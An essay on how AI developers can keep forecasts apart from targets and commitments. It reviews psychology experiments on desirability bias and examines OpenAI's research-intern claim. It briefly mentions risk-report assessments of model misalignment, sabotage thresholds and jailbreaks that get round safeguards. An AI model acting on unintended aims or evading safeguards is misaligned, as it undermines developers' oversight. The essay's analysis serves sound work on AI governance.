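# Keeping AI developers' internal forecasts separate from their goals and targets

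## Forecasts, targets and commitments at AI developers

AI developers such as Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) train large AI models, sell access to them and use them in their own research. They set goals for what the models should be able to do, such as OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern, and for safety work, such as finishing a filter by autumn. They also have to estimate whether they will meet these goals and whether a finished model is safe enough to release.

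The people who commit to a target are often the same people who forecast whether it will be met. For example, a manager who has promised the board a filter by autumn also reports to the board on its progress. People tend to overestimate the likelihood of outcomes they want, which psychologists call desirability bias or wishful thinking. Keeping forecasts separate from goals means arranging the work so that the estimate does not depend on what the company wants to hear.

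### One safeguard, described three ways

A forecast is a statement, with a probability or a range, of what its author expects to happen, whether or not anyone wants it. A target is an outcome an organisation tries to bring about, and managers often set targets higher than they expect to reach, to encourage effort. A commitment is a promise to act in a stated way, often when a stated condition is met.

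In a hypothetical case, a developer is training a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. One of its teams is building a classifier, a second model that reads users' requests and blocks the dangerous ones. Management has set a target of having the classifier ready by 1 June. Asked in private, the lead engineer forecasts a 35% chance that it will be ready by then. The company has also made a public commitment not to release the model without the classifier.

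The 35% forecast is consistent with keeping the June target, since the target may well make the team work faster. But everyone else should take the forecast into account in their plans. If the company means to keep its promise, the chance of a release by 1 June cannot be higher than 35%, however polished the model is. If the model itself has an 80% chance of being finished by then, independently of the classifier, the chance of a release is 0.8 × 0.35, or 28%. A sales department that has heard only the target will tell customers to expect the model in June.

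Suppose the engineer, who is responsible for the target, tells management that the classifier has an 80% chance of being ready by 1 June, instead of 35%. Management schedules the launch and customers sign contracts. On 1 June the classifier still lets attacks through. The company can disappoint its customers, break its promise, or decide that "ready" meant something weaker. Redefining "ready" is the easiest option and the hardest for an outsider to notice. A forecast therefore needs resolution criteria, a written rule for judging later whether the event happened. For example, the rule could be that the classifier stops 99 of the 100 attacks in a test set that the company fixed in April.

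The forecast also depends on a plan. The engineer's 35% assumes the present team and deadline. It might be 50% with five more engineers and 20% with no deadline. A forecaster who doesn't write down the assumed plan can easily end up answering "what could you manage if everything went well?", which is a question about the target, instead of "what do you expect?"

AI developers' documents contain forecasts, targets and commitments, sometimes on the same page. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to keeping a public list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One such goal, archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to develop an in-house method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards)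 that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic separately stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and it finished on 6 October 2026. This separates the target from the forecast, which is better than most companies manage. But "moderate confidence" could mean 50% or 75%, so nobody can check Anthropic's calibration (how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen).

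### Safety policies, thresholds and risk reports

Developers make many of the decisions that rest on such forecasts under a safety policy, a document that sets out how a developer will handle the risk of catastrophe from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and note that California, New York and the European Union based AI laws on them. The policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer calls for stronger safeguards or a fuller risk assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic has thresholds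 for help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage, and for automated research and development. In February 2026 it dropped an earlier commitment to pause, so crossing a threshold no longer obliges it to stop.

A risk report is a developer's periodic document that rates the risks of its models and gives the evidence for the ratings. Anthropic's policy requires its reports to cover how each kind of catastrophe might happen, what the models can do, which mitigations (measures meant to lower a risk, such as filters, monitors or tighter security) are in place, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), from February, rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty about the second rating. Its summary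 gives no probabilities for these ratings. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers never intended, into eight numbered claims, one of which is that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". A risk report is therefore largely a series of forecasts, and readers have to ask who made each one and what result they hoped for.

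### The estimates that matter most

Estimating when a capability will arrive falls mainly to the developer's own researchers and executives, because only they see the unreleased models and the internal data on progress. Their estimate determines when safeguards have to be ready, and some safeguards take many months to build. At Anthropic, whether a threshold counts as met can also depend on a forecast. The company's policy treats the automated-research threshold as crossed if the company does "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to the automation of research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's stock-market prospectus in which the company announced, on 10 November 2026, that it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. There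 is good reason to allow this, because benchmarks lag, and by the time they show faster progress the research behind it is already done. But it also means that a safety decision now rests directly on a forecast, and Zinner points out that the public has too little of the forecasting evidence to assess it.

A model's safety readiness is whether it is safe enough, with its safeguards, to release or to use inside the company. At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft a report, which colleagues criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, are usually told afterwards. They have to approve the decision only when the case relies heavily on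 the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. The chief executive therefore has the final say on the risk assessment while also being responsible for the company's revenue. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends what safeguards a model needs.

The team that builds a safeguard usually knows best whether it will work, but the launch date and the company's estimate of how much risk it has removed may depend on the team's answer. People can also easily confuse whether a safeguard will be finished with whether it will lower the risk once it is. In July 2026 Anthropic had "moderate confidence" in a goal that included checking a sample of its training data against the principles it publishes for Claude. It ran the check, but reported by October that the check had caught nothing that existing reviews missed and that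 the company no longer ran it routinely. That part of the goal would count as a success in a forecast that covered only completion.

### The answer people want changes with the occasion

Developers are not always biased in the same direction, so a reader cannot apply a standard correction, such as adding six months to every date.

A company that is raising money has reason to favor early dates for powerful capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making the automation of AI research the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Investors paying that price presumably want rapid progress, as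 do many of the researchers a company hopes to hire.

A company that assesses its own model and wants to ship it has a reason to find that the model falls below the danger threshold. Williams and Freund describe this incentive under Anthropic's earlier policy, when declaring a threshold reached would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic gave this as one justification for rewriting the policy. The judgments involved leave room for the incentive to influence the result. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) conceded that confidently ruling out its then threshold for AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its August report it estimated that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, which is where the threshold is set. The nonprofit evaluator METR saw the unredacted version and, as Zinner reports, calculated a factor of 1.97 from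 the company's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that catastrophic risk from the models was low but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed", but with a margin of 0.03, a very slight preference for one answer would be enough to produce it.

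Both pressures were present in the same week of November. In the safety document for its newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". One day later, the prospectus amendment declared the threshold met. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's whole trajectory. There is also no evidence that the company's wishes shaped either statement, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk early. Still, each statement was the commercially convenient one for its audience, and an outsider cannot tell whether a convenient statement is true without seeing how the company reached it.

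Caution can also benefit a developer. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). The company's shares jumped on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei also writes in the essay that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. An alarming assessment can therefore help a developer, especially if customers take "dangerous" to mean "powerful".

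Staff who worry about AI also have reasons to prefer some forecasts over others. A researcher who has warned for years that progress will be fast looks prescient if it is. A finding of "below threshold" may weaken the case for her team's budget, and she wants her own safeguard to be found effective. She may also own shares. The day before Anthropic's flotation, the Center for AI Safety released a statement criticising the company's risk-taking, and it now has more than 1,000 signatories. Anyone who signs such a statement has a public position to defend, as does an executive who has promised investors rapid progress. Moving a forecast from the product team to the safety team may be an improvement, but the safety team will have its own preferences about the result.

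### Why targets should stay

Giving up ambitious targets and planning only around what people expect would be a mistake. Safety work competes for staff and computing power with products that have launch dates, and it tends to lose when it has no date of its own. Anthropic gives this as its reason for publishing safety goals, which it says serve as a "forcing function" for work that needs several parts of the company to cooperate and can conflict with commercial priorities. The company counts this effect among its policy's past successes. This is its own judgment, unsupported by any comparison, but the mechanism is familiar.

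Merging forecasts with targets would also make the forecasts less accurate. If management turns the engineer's forecast into her deadline, she has a strong incentive to predict slower progress, because that gives her an easier target. Her forecasts would then be too pessimistic instead of too optimistic. It is better to let managers set the June date as ambitiously as they like, and to make sure that the 35% forecast reaches the people who decide on the release without passing through anyone who will be judged on meeting that date.

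| Estimate | Who wants which answer | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| When a capability will arrive | Soon: executives raising money or recruiting, and people who have publicly warned of fast progress. Later: teams whose safeguards are not ready. | Forecast too late: the capability comes before the safeguards. Too early: wasted spending and less belief in the next warning. |
| Whether a model is safe to release | Safe: product and sales staff, and executives with a rival close behind. Not safe: staff who favour delay, and sometimes executives whose company gains from looking careful. | Wrongly "safe": serious harm, much of it to people outside the company. Wrongly "unsafe": lost revenue, and benefits that users go without. |
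| Whether a mitigation will work | Yes: the team that built it, and managers whose launch depends on it. No: advocates of a different safeguard or a slower release. | Too hopeful: the company relies on a safeguard that fails or comes late. Too gloomy: it drops a useful safeguard or delays for nothing. |

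## How much wanting an outcome changes the forecast

The incentives at AI developers distort forecasts only if wanting an outcome changes how likely people say it is. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s. People asked to predict what will happen lean strongly towards the outcome they want, but when asked for probabilities, their answers usually shift much less, and in some experiments hardly at all.

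### What counts as desirability bias

An overestimate counts as desirability bias only if wanting the outcome caused it. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, separate this bias from ordinary overoptimism, which often has nothing to do with desire. People may underestimate their risk of a disease because they don't know its risk factors. An engineer may underestimate how long a filter will take to build because she has never built one, or because planners generally underestimate how long their own tasks take. She would make the same mistake even if she hoped the filter would fail. So giving the forecast to someone with no stake in the result removes only the errors that the stake causes, and not, for example, those that come from inexperience with filters.

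Desirability bias is also narrower than motivated reasoning, which is people's general tendency to reach conclusions they like, as when they rate a test as less valid after doing badly on it. Krizan and Windschitl find the evidence for motivated reasoning compelling, but they doubt that it carries over fully to forecasts. A forecaster usually knows she will find out whether she was right, and she may also hold back her optimism for fear of disappointment.

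That check is weak for some of the most important estimates at AI developers. Developers can check a forecast that a classifier will be ready by 1 June when that date arrives. They may never be able to check a judgment that a model's catastrophic risk is "low", because a year without a catastrophe is consistent with a risk of either 0.1% or 5%. The broader evidence on motivated reasoning probably applies more directly to such judgments than to forecasts of dates.

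People tend to expect the outcomes they want. In the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's expected their own candidate to win. Krizan and Windschitl cite similar links among football fans and professional investment managers. But these correlations don't prove that the wish produced the expectation. Some voters start supporting a candidate because they think he will win, and what voters know about a candidate can shape both their preference and their forecast.

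A survey of AI developers would have the same problem. If their staff expected powerful AI sooner than outsiders did, the gap could come from wishful thinking, from the staff's access to unreleased models, or from recruitment, since people who already expect powerful AI soon have more reason to join. To isolate the effect of desire, a researcher has to randomly assign people an outcome to want and test whether their forecasts shift toward it.

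### The marked-card experiment

In a classic 1951 test of how wanting an outcome changes a forecast, the psychologist Marks showed children packs of cards in which a known share, from 10% to 90%, had a picture. Drawing a picture would win the child a point with some packs and lose her one with others. Before each draw, the child said whether she really expected a picture. When 10% of the cards had pictures, almost half the children expected one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller gap, with 61% expecting the marked card when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

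Krizan and Windschitl searched for every experiment of this general kind. They required that the researchers had varied how much people wanted an outcome, and that the participants could not influence it. They found 17 reports, 15 of them published, and pooled the results separately by type of answer:

- In games of chance where people predicted what would happen, wanting the outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26 (12 samples, 841 people). Someone who would predict an unwanted card half the time would predict the same card 69% of the time if she wanted it.
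- In games of chance where people gave a probability or a confidence rating, the effect was 0.01 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero (nine samples, 286 people).
- For more lifelike events, such as who would win a dart contest, wanting the outcome raised people's probabilities by 0.20 standard deviations (five samples, 409 people). By convention this is a small effect, and it varied widely between studies.

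They found no experiments on yes-or-no predictions about lifelike events. This gap matters because "Will it be ready by June?" is that type of question.

Krizan and Windschitl called the evidence for the bias "surprisingly thin". Only the marked-card design had produced the effect repeatedly in different laboratories, and a prediction about a shuffled pack may reveal little about what a person believes. The effect looked largest for packs in which half the cards were marked, though the differences between packs were not statistically significant. With such a pack, the pleasant answer is as likely to be right as the other. As early as 1954, the psychologist Rotter had objected that the prizes might change what people said without changing what they expected.

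### Guessing in the hopeful direction

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, investigated what causes the marked-card result. Desire might distort how people read the evidence, so that "four cards out of ten" feels like more when the card is a winner. Or people might read the evidence correctly but require less of it before predicting something pleasant. The researchers favoured a third explanation, biased guessing, in which people assess the evidence realistically but guess the outcome they want when a prediction feels arbitrary. They also worried that experimenters in the older studies, who knew which cards were winners, had given the answer away by their tone of voice.

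To test whether the experimenter's tone of voice caused the bias, the first experiment had a computer tell each student, out of the experimenter's sight, whether a card would win her a dollar, lose her a dollar or do nothing. Each of the 15 students made predictions for 30 packs and earned 25 cents for every correct one. The bias was as strong as before, so tone of voice can't explain it.

The second experiment added trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion is louder. A student might learn that she would win a dollar if the answer was the whale, whatever she said. The bias nearly vanished on these questions. If desire distorted how students read evidence, or lowered their standard for accepting a pleasant answer, the bias should have been at least as large as it was with cards, since vague knowledge about whales is easier to distort than a count of cards. Students who leaned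 even slightly towards the lion were apparently unwilling to contradict themselves. The bias returned in the third experiment, which added questions students had no basis for answering, such as which of two unfamiliar men invented the lava lamp.

In the fourth, some students predicted which card the experimenter had drawn, while others moved a slider between "definitely" one card and "definitely" the other. The slider group showed a gap of only five percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant.

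| Experiment and question | Answer when the outcome wins $1 | Answer when it costs $1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which card will come up? | 68.7% | 38.0% | 30.7 points |
| 2. Which card will come up? | 66.7% | 40.7% | 26.0 points |
| 2. Trivia with some basis for an answer | 57.9% | 52.3% | 5.6 points |
| 3. Trivia with almost no basis for an answer | 48.3% | 30.8% | 17.5 points |
| 4. Which card came up? | 72.3% | 37.7% | 34.6 points |
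| 4. How likely is each card? (average on the slider) | 52.8% | 47.8% | 5.0 points |

The fifth experiment is the most useful for anyone who has to collect forecasts. Each of 44 students gave two answers about every pack, first a "statistical assessment" and then a "hunch or intuition". The assessments showed no significant bias, while the hunches leaned towards the cards that paid. So the students could keep their hopes out of their answers when asked for a statistical assessment.

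These were small experiments on undergraduates, and the contrast between the two sets of trivia questions was not itself statistically significant. A more serious limitation is that the card experiments gave students the odds. A student who knows that four cards in ten carry the mark can answer 40%, but an engineer forecasting whether a classifier will hold up against attackers has to estimate the probability without being given one.

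### When nobody supplies the odds

In later experiments, participants did not know the odds. For *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues staged races between toy cars, so that participants were unsure about both the facts (which car was faster) and chance (what would happen on the track). The first study randomly assigned 53 students to a blue or a yellow team. They examined each pair of cars, predicted the winner and collected points towards a snack whenever their team's car won.

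When the two cars looked equally fast, students predicted a yellow win in 75% of races if yellow was their team, and in 43% if it was not. The gap was much smaller when one car looked faster. The figures were 85% and 83% when the yellow car looked faster, and 10% and 2% when it looked slower. The researchers pooled this study with their later ones, including a computer game with 256 online participants, and found a large average effect of 1.11 standard deviations. The bias was reliably bigger when the evidence was close to even.

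Wishful predictions do not depend on the outcome being a matter of luck. The bias appeared even when practically no chance was involved. Random bumps on the track, which sometimes let the slower car win, made no significant difference in the car races, and randomness made only a small difference in the computer game. These results count against the biased-guessing account, in which people indulge their hopes when a prediction feels arbitrary, because more randomness should then have produced more bias. Biased guessing may still explain the card experiments.

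The finding about evenly balanced evidence matters most for decisions at a threshold. METR's figure for Anthropic's research speed-up was 1.97 against a threshold of 2, which is almost evenly balanced evidence. Capability thresholds will produce many such cases, because improving models get close to a threshold before they cross it. The toy-car results suggest that a yes-or-no verdict from someone with a stake in the outcome is least trustworthy in these cases.

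All the toy-car results concern predictions of who will win. Park, Windschitl and colleagues compared predictions with judgments of likelihood when participants weren't given the odds, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*. They showed 269 students the closing minutes of a college basketball game between a red and a white team. A coin toss decided which team each student would support, and the student would get a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when white had the ball but trailed by a point. Some students then predicted which team would win, and others judged which team was more likely to win.

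Predicting the winner and judging which team is more likely to win are logically the same question, and both versions offered the same two answers. Among students who predicted the winner, 76% of red's supporters and 26% of white's chose red. Among those who judged which team was more likely to win, 71% of red's supporters and 69% of white's chose red. The change of wording reduced the gap from 50 points to less than two.

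The second contest, an obstacle race between two athletes, shows that asking about likelihood does not always help that much. One athlete, Hobie, led throughout, with his rival Cody close behind. Students would avoid a dull writing task if their own athlete won. When asked who would win, 83% of Hobie's supporters and 18% of Cody's chose Hobie. When asked who was more likely to win, 85% and 56% did. Asking about likelihood therefore cut the effect of desire by more than half, from 65 points to 29. Replacing the two options with a six-point scale did not reduce the gap significantly further.

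In both contests, nearly all the difference came from supporters of the side that was behind. Supporters of the leader hope for the outcome the evidence already favors, so the wording has little effect on their answers. A company should therefore worry most about wording when a project is behind schedule and its team still says it will finish on time.

Park and colleagues think people hear "who will win?" differently from "who is more likely to win?" In a separate study, 101 people imagined a co-worker asking about a close football game. They thought the co-worker was asking more for a hunch with the first question and more for an assessment with the second. The difference was modest, about half a point on a five-point scale.

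Park and colleagues can only speculate about why bias survived in the likelihood judgments about the race but not in those about the basketball game. One difference is that the students in the race study knew beforehand that they would have to make a prediction, which may have led them to look for encouraging signs while they watched. If so, asking for a probability at the end comes too late to remove all of the bias. The same problem could also affect AI developers, where teams spend months watching their own projects, knowing that someone will ask how they are going.

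Professionals can also give predictions that do not match their own probabilities. Park and colleagues cite a study by Milkov (2020) in which many petroleum experts predicted that an exploration well would succeed even though they had put its chance of success below 30%. A company therefore cannot work out an expert's probability from her yes-or-no prediction, though the mismatch does not show that desire was responsible.

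### Wishful thinking about threats

A person who assesses a dangerous model often hopes that something bad is absent, which is different from hoping for a prize. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on this kind of hope, with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 participants in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for about a seventh of a second and said whether it tilted left or right. One direction carried a one-in-three chance of a painful electric shock a few seconds later. The shock depended only on the real pattern, so giving the other answer could not prevent it and could only make a participant feel better for a few seconds.

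Participants identified the dangerous patterns less accurately than the safe ones. The effect also appeared with different visual tasks and in online experiments that replaced the shock with a loss of money. It was stronger when the pattern was harder to make out. Some people were consistently more prone to it, which suggests that an organisation could use past forecasts to learn whose judgment to discount.

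In the fifth experiment, some of the 600 participants saw a monetary outcome described as a loss, and others saw the same kind of outcome described as a gain. Wishful thinking appeared for losses but not for gains, where people were if anything too pessimistic. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier laboratory studies, which mostly offered prizes, had mixed results. It may also mean that studies with prizes understate the bias in judgments about danger. But a threat is not necessary for the bias, since the fans in the basketball and toy-car studies were hoping for candy bars and snacks, and their predictions were strongly biased.

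These experiments measure how people interpret evidence about existing facts, so they resemble a safety assessment more closely than a forecast of a date. When a developer assesses a finished model, the model either already has dangerous abilities or doesn't, and the assessor has to interpret ambiguous test results. In the fourth card experiment, students were just as biased about a card that the experimenter had already drawn, which also suggests that wanting an outcome can bias judgments about settled facts.

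### What paying for accuracy does

An obvious remedy is to reward people for being right. Engelmann and colleagues set out the reasoning in a simple model, in which a person weighs the comfort of a hopeful belief against its costs. She ends up lowering her belief in the danger by

σqZ / (M + 2λ)

where σ is how much anxiety matters to her, q is the chance of the shock if the dangerous pattern is there, Z is how bad the shock would be, M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of fooling herself, which is greater when the evidence is clear. If the model is right, a larger prize should reduce wishful thinking, clearer evidence should reduce it too, and a worse threat should increase it.

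Only the prediction about clear evidence held up well. The researchers varied the prize by a factor of up to 200, for example from 5 pence to £10. In the first three experiments, participants took longer to answer when the prize was large and said they concentrated harder, but their answers were no more accurate and no less wishful. Larger losses made people more anxious but did not significantly increase the bias.

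In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a field of 100 dots contained more red or more blue, so they could count. The larger prize did reduce wishful thinking in this case, specifically among the people who worked harder and became more accurate. The money seems to have worked by getting people to collect more evidence, and it had no effect when they had no way to collect more.

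Other studies give little reason to expect a larger effect from paying people for accuracy. In Krizan and Windschitl's analysis of predictions in games of chance, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.09 in experiments that encouraged accuracy through instructions or money, and by 2.31 in those that did not. The difference was not significant, but with only five samples in the first group, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Engelmann and colleagues also cite a study in which payments of up to $50 did not correct football fans' excessive optimism about their teams.

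A bonus for accurate forecasts is therefore unlikely to help an AI developer much by itself. The forecaster also needs the time, computing power and access to run another round of tests.

### A season of football forecasts

The experiments described so far all gave people a mild wish that lasted for minutes. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, suspected that earlier researchers had found so little bias because their prizes were small. They therefore studied fans of American football teams in the National Football League (NFL), who already had strong wishes of their own. Before each week of the 17-week 2008 season, fans predicted the winner and margin of every game. The researchers paid each fan $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins, and published everyone's earnings on a website.

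Of the 728 fans who took part, 386 completed at least 14 weeks. They predicted that their own team would win 69% of the time, while those teams actually won about half their games. Fans might know more about their own team or tend to support good ones, so the researchers controlled for the bookmakers' expected margin, the quality of the teams and how familiar each fan was with them. This only reduced the effect of supporting a team from 19 percentage points to 16. Fans were also more optimistic in weeks when they said they wanted a win more. Pacific Standard's *Hope Springs Eternal for NFL Fans* quotes the researchers as saying that teams neutral observers favoured only 30% of the time became "50/50 propositions" to people who wanted them to win.

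The fans weren't randomly assigned to their teams, so this study is weaker evidence about cause than the experiments. It is useful because it followed the fans for months. They got a clear result every week, earned money for accuracy and had a public record of their performance, which is better feedback than most forecasters at AI companies are likely to get. Yet they were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks.

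Over the season, their predictions about their own teams became more closely correlated with the results, so they did get better at telling which games their team was likelier to win. Massey and colleagues compare two weather forecasters to explain how this improvement is compatible with a constant bias. One predicts the city's average temperature every day, so she is right on average but cannot tell a warm day from a cold one. The other distinguishes warm days from cold ones very well but always predicts ten degrees too many. Like the second forecaster, a safety team may rank its projects correctly from most to least likely to succeed and still overestimate each project's chances. A manager who sees that the ranking is good may wrongly conclude that the probabilities are accurate too.

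### Do the findings carry over to AI developers?

The participants in these studies were children, students, sports fans and online workers. None were people who build AI systems, so the studies provide no figure that a reader could subtract from a developer's forecast. How well the findings apply to developers depends mostly on whether the forecaster can influence the outcome.

Most of the experiments deliberately use outcomes that participants can't influence. When people can affect a result, wanting it is a legitimate reason to expect it. Krizan and Windschitl give the example of a runner whose desire to win makes her train harder, which improves her chances. Similarly, the engineer's classifier in the previous section had a 35% chance of being ready by 1 June with a deadline and 20% without one. The deadline adds 15 points to the actual chance, so including them in her forecast is not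 a bias. If she tells management 80%, that figure is 45 points too high, though desire may not explain the whole error. She may also have overestimated how much her effort can achieve, or she may believe 35% and be telling management what it wants to hear.

A test of desirability bias at an AI developer would therefore have to account for effort when comparing forecasts with results, or use outcomes that the forecaster cannot affect. Some of the most important outcomes are of the second type. For example, once a model has finished training, no one's hopes can change whether it can help an amateur make a pathogen. The laboratory evidence on desirability bias applies fairly directly to forecasts of that kind, and much less directly to forecasts of whether a team will finish its work by autumn.

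It is hard to say whether other differences would make wishful thinking stronger or weaker at an AI company. The stakes there are far larger than a candy bar. The football study suggests that strong wishes produce a lasting bias, but larger losses did not measurably increase wishful thinking in the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues. Staff at AI developers also know much more about their subject than students know about toy cars. That knowledge helps when it clearly favors one outcome, but otherwise it can give people reasons to be hopeful. In an experiment by Klein (1999), which Krizan and Windschitl describe, participants stood to win $15 if a particular contestant won a ten-round contest. The prize affected their estimates only if they had first learned that the contestant they were rating had won the opening round. A team with months of internal results will usually be able to find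 an encouraging one.

Rotter's objection to the card experiments applies more strongly inside a company, because a manager may gain a budget or a promotion by misstating what she expects, whereas a student gains little. A board that relies on her forecast is misled at first whether or not she believes it, but the remedies differ. Private forecasting can help if she is changing her answer to please her superiors, but it will not correct a hopeful belief that she sincerely holds.

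Given this evidence, it is reasonable to expect some bias from forecasters who have a stake in the outcome, especially when they give yes-or-no answers to close questions. The evidence does not justify assuming that every optimistic forecast from a developer is wrong or that stated probabilities are worthless.

### How to ask the question

The easiest precaution is to ask how likely a specific outcome is instead of whether it will happen. "Will the classifier be ready by 1 June?" encourages people to answer with a hunch, and probably also to show loyalty to the project. They are more likely to make an assessment if the question is "How likely is it that the classifier will stop 99 of the 100 test attacks by 1 June, with the present team?" Similarly, at a release meeting, it would be better to collect each person's probability of a specified failure than to ask each of them whether the model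 is safe. This won't remove the bias entirely, as the obstacle race shows, but it takes almost no effort and gives the people who decide more information.

Asking people separately what they hope for may also help. In the fifth card experiment, students who had one scale for their assessment and another for their hunch showed no measurable bias in their assessments. Windschitl and colleagues could not tell whether the two scales or the strong instructions prevented the bias, and the students knew the odds, so the method needs a trial on real projects before anyone relies on it. A quarterly review form could have separate boxes for what the team is aiming for, what it expects and how confident it is. A team leader who has recorded her ambition in the first box has less need to express it in the others.

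When the answers are close to even, or close to a threshold, gathering more evidence helps more than asking for more opinions. Clear evidence reduced wishful thinking in the toy-car races and in the experiments with shocks and losses. If tests cannot distinguish between the two possibilities, the company can at least give the judgment to someone who has no preference between them.

Park and colleagues warn of a drawback to asking for probabilities, which is that people's behaviour may follow their predictions more closely than their stated probabilities. In the basketball study, an additional measure of behaviour did track the predictions. A team could therefore report a realistic 40% chance of finishing the classifier on time and still not prepare for missing the date. Whoever collects the forecast should also ask what the team has done to prepare for a delay, such as drafting a later launch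 date or starting work on a second safeguard.

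## Forecasting when a capability will arrive

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it said it had the intern. This is an example of a developer publicly setting a target and then judging for itself whether it had met it.

### Goals that sounded like predictions

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented the dates on a livestream (OpenAI, 2025). They attached no probability to either date, and their descriptions imply very different probabilities. Pachocki spoke of "internal goals and goal timelines" that the company used for planning, and warned that it "may be quite wrong about them". Altman called both dates "plausible" and recalled that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". Minutes later,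 while explaining why the company would need far more computing power, Altman spoke of Pachocki's research plans coming to fruition, "which we think it will".

A plausible event might have a 20% chance, but a company that thinks something will happen should give it more than 50%. Journalists had to decide whether OpenAI's date for an AI research intern was a forecast or a goal. The Information reported it as a "very specific prediction", while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* presented it as a goal.

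The difference mattered to anyone judging OpenAI's finances. On the same livestream, Altman disclosed that the company had taken on about $1.4 trillion of obligations for computing infrastructure over many years. That spending looks much safer if the intern has an 80% chance of arriving on time than if it has a 20% chance. Altman could have told viewers what the company expected, without weakening the goal, by adding a sentence such as "we give this a 60% chance".

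### Who decided that the intern had arrived

OpenAI set the goal, chose the definition, collected the data and judged the result. Its announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), attributes the success to "our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, points out that the company published the announcement under its own name, with no individual author.

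The most widely repeated figure in the announcement is that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, for example by writing and running code.) This figure measures how long the agents ran. If a researcher ran four agents for a little over six hours, their running time would add up to 3.1 eight-hour workdays, whether or not any of their work was useful. But Kahn described the figure as more than three days of "research output". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets it better, as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

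Success rates are more relevant to the definition. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The success rate generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Those tasks are also much shorter than "a few days". And because researchers chose what to delegate, the sample probably overrepresents work they already thought agents could do.

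OpenAI published further figures in November, two months after the announcement. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents working without human help were still completing only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They were also failing 75% of complex coding tasks that involved inference (running trained models).

The September claim could still be true. The definition allows for human direction, and a system "can" do a three-day task if it sometimes succeeds with help. If "can" means finishing most such tasks alone, the claim looks wrong. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the intervention rate, which weakens its own case, and for calling its measurements preliminary. But the announcement's text gives no required success rate for the intern, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI met the goal.

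### Did resolution criteria exist beforehand?

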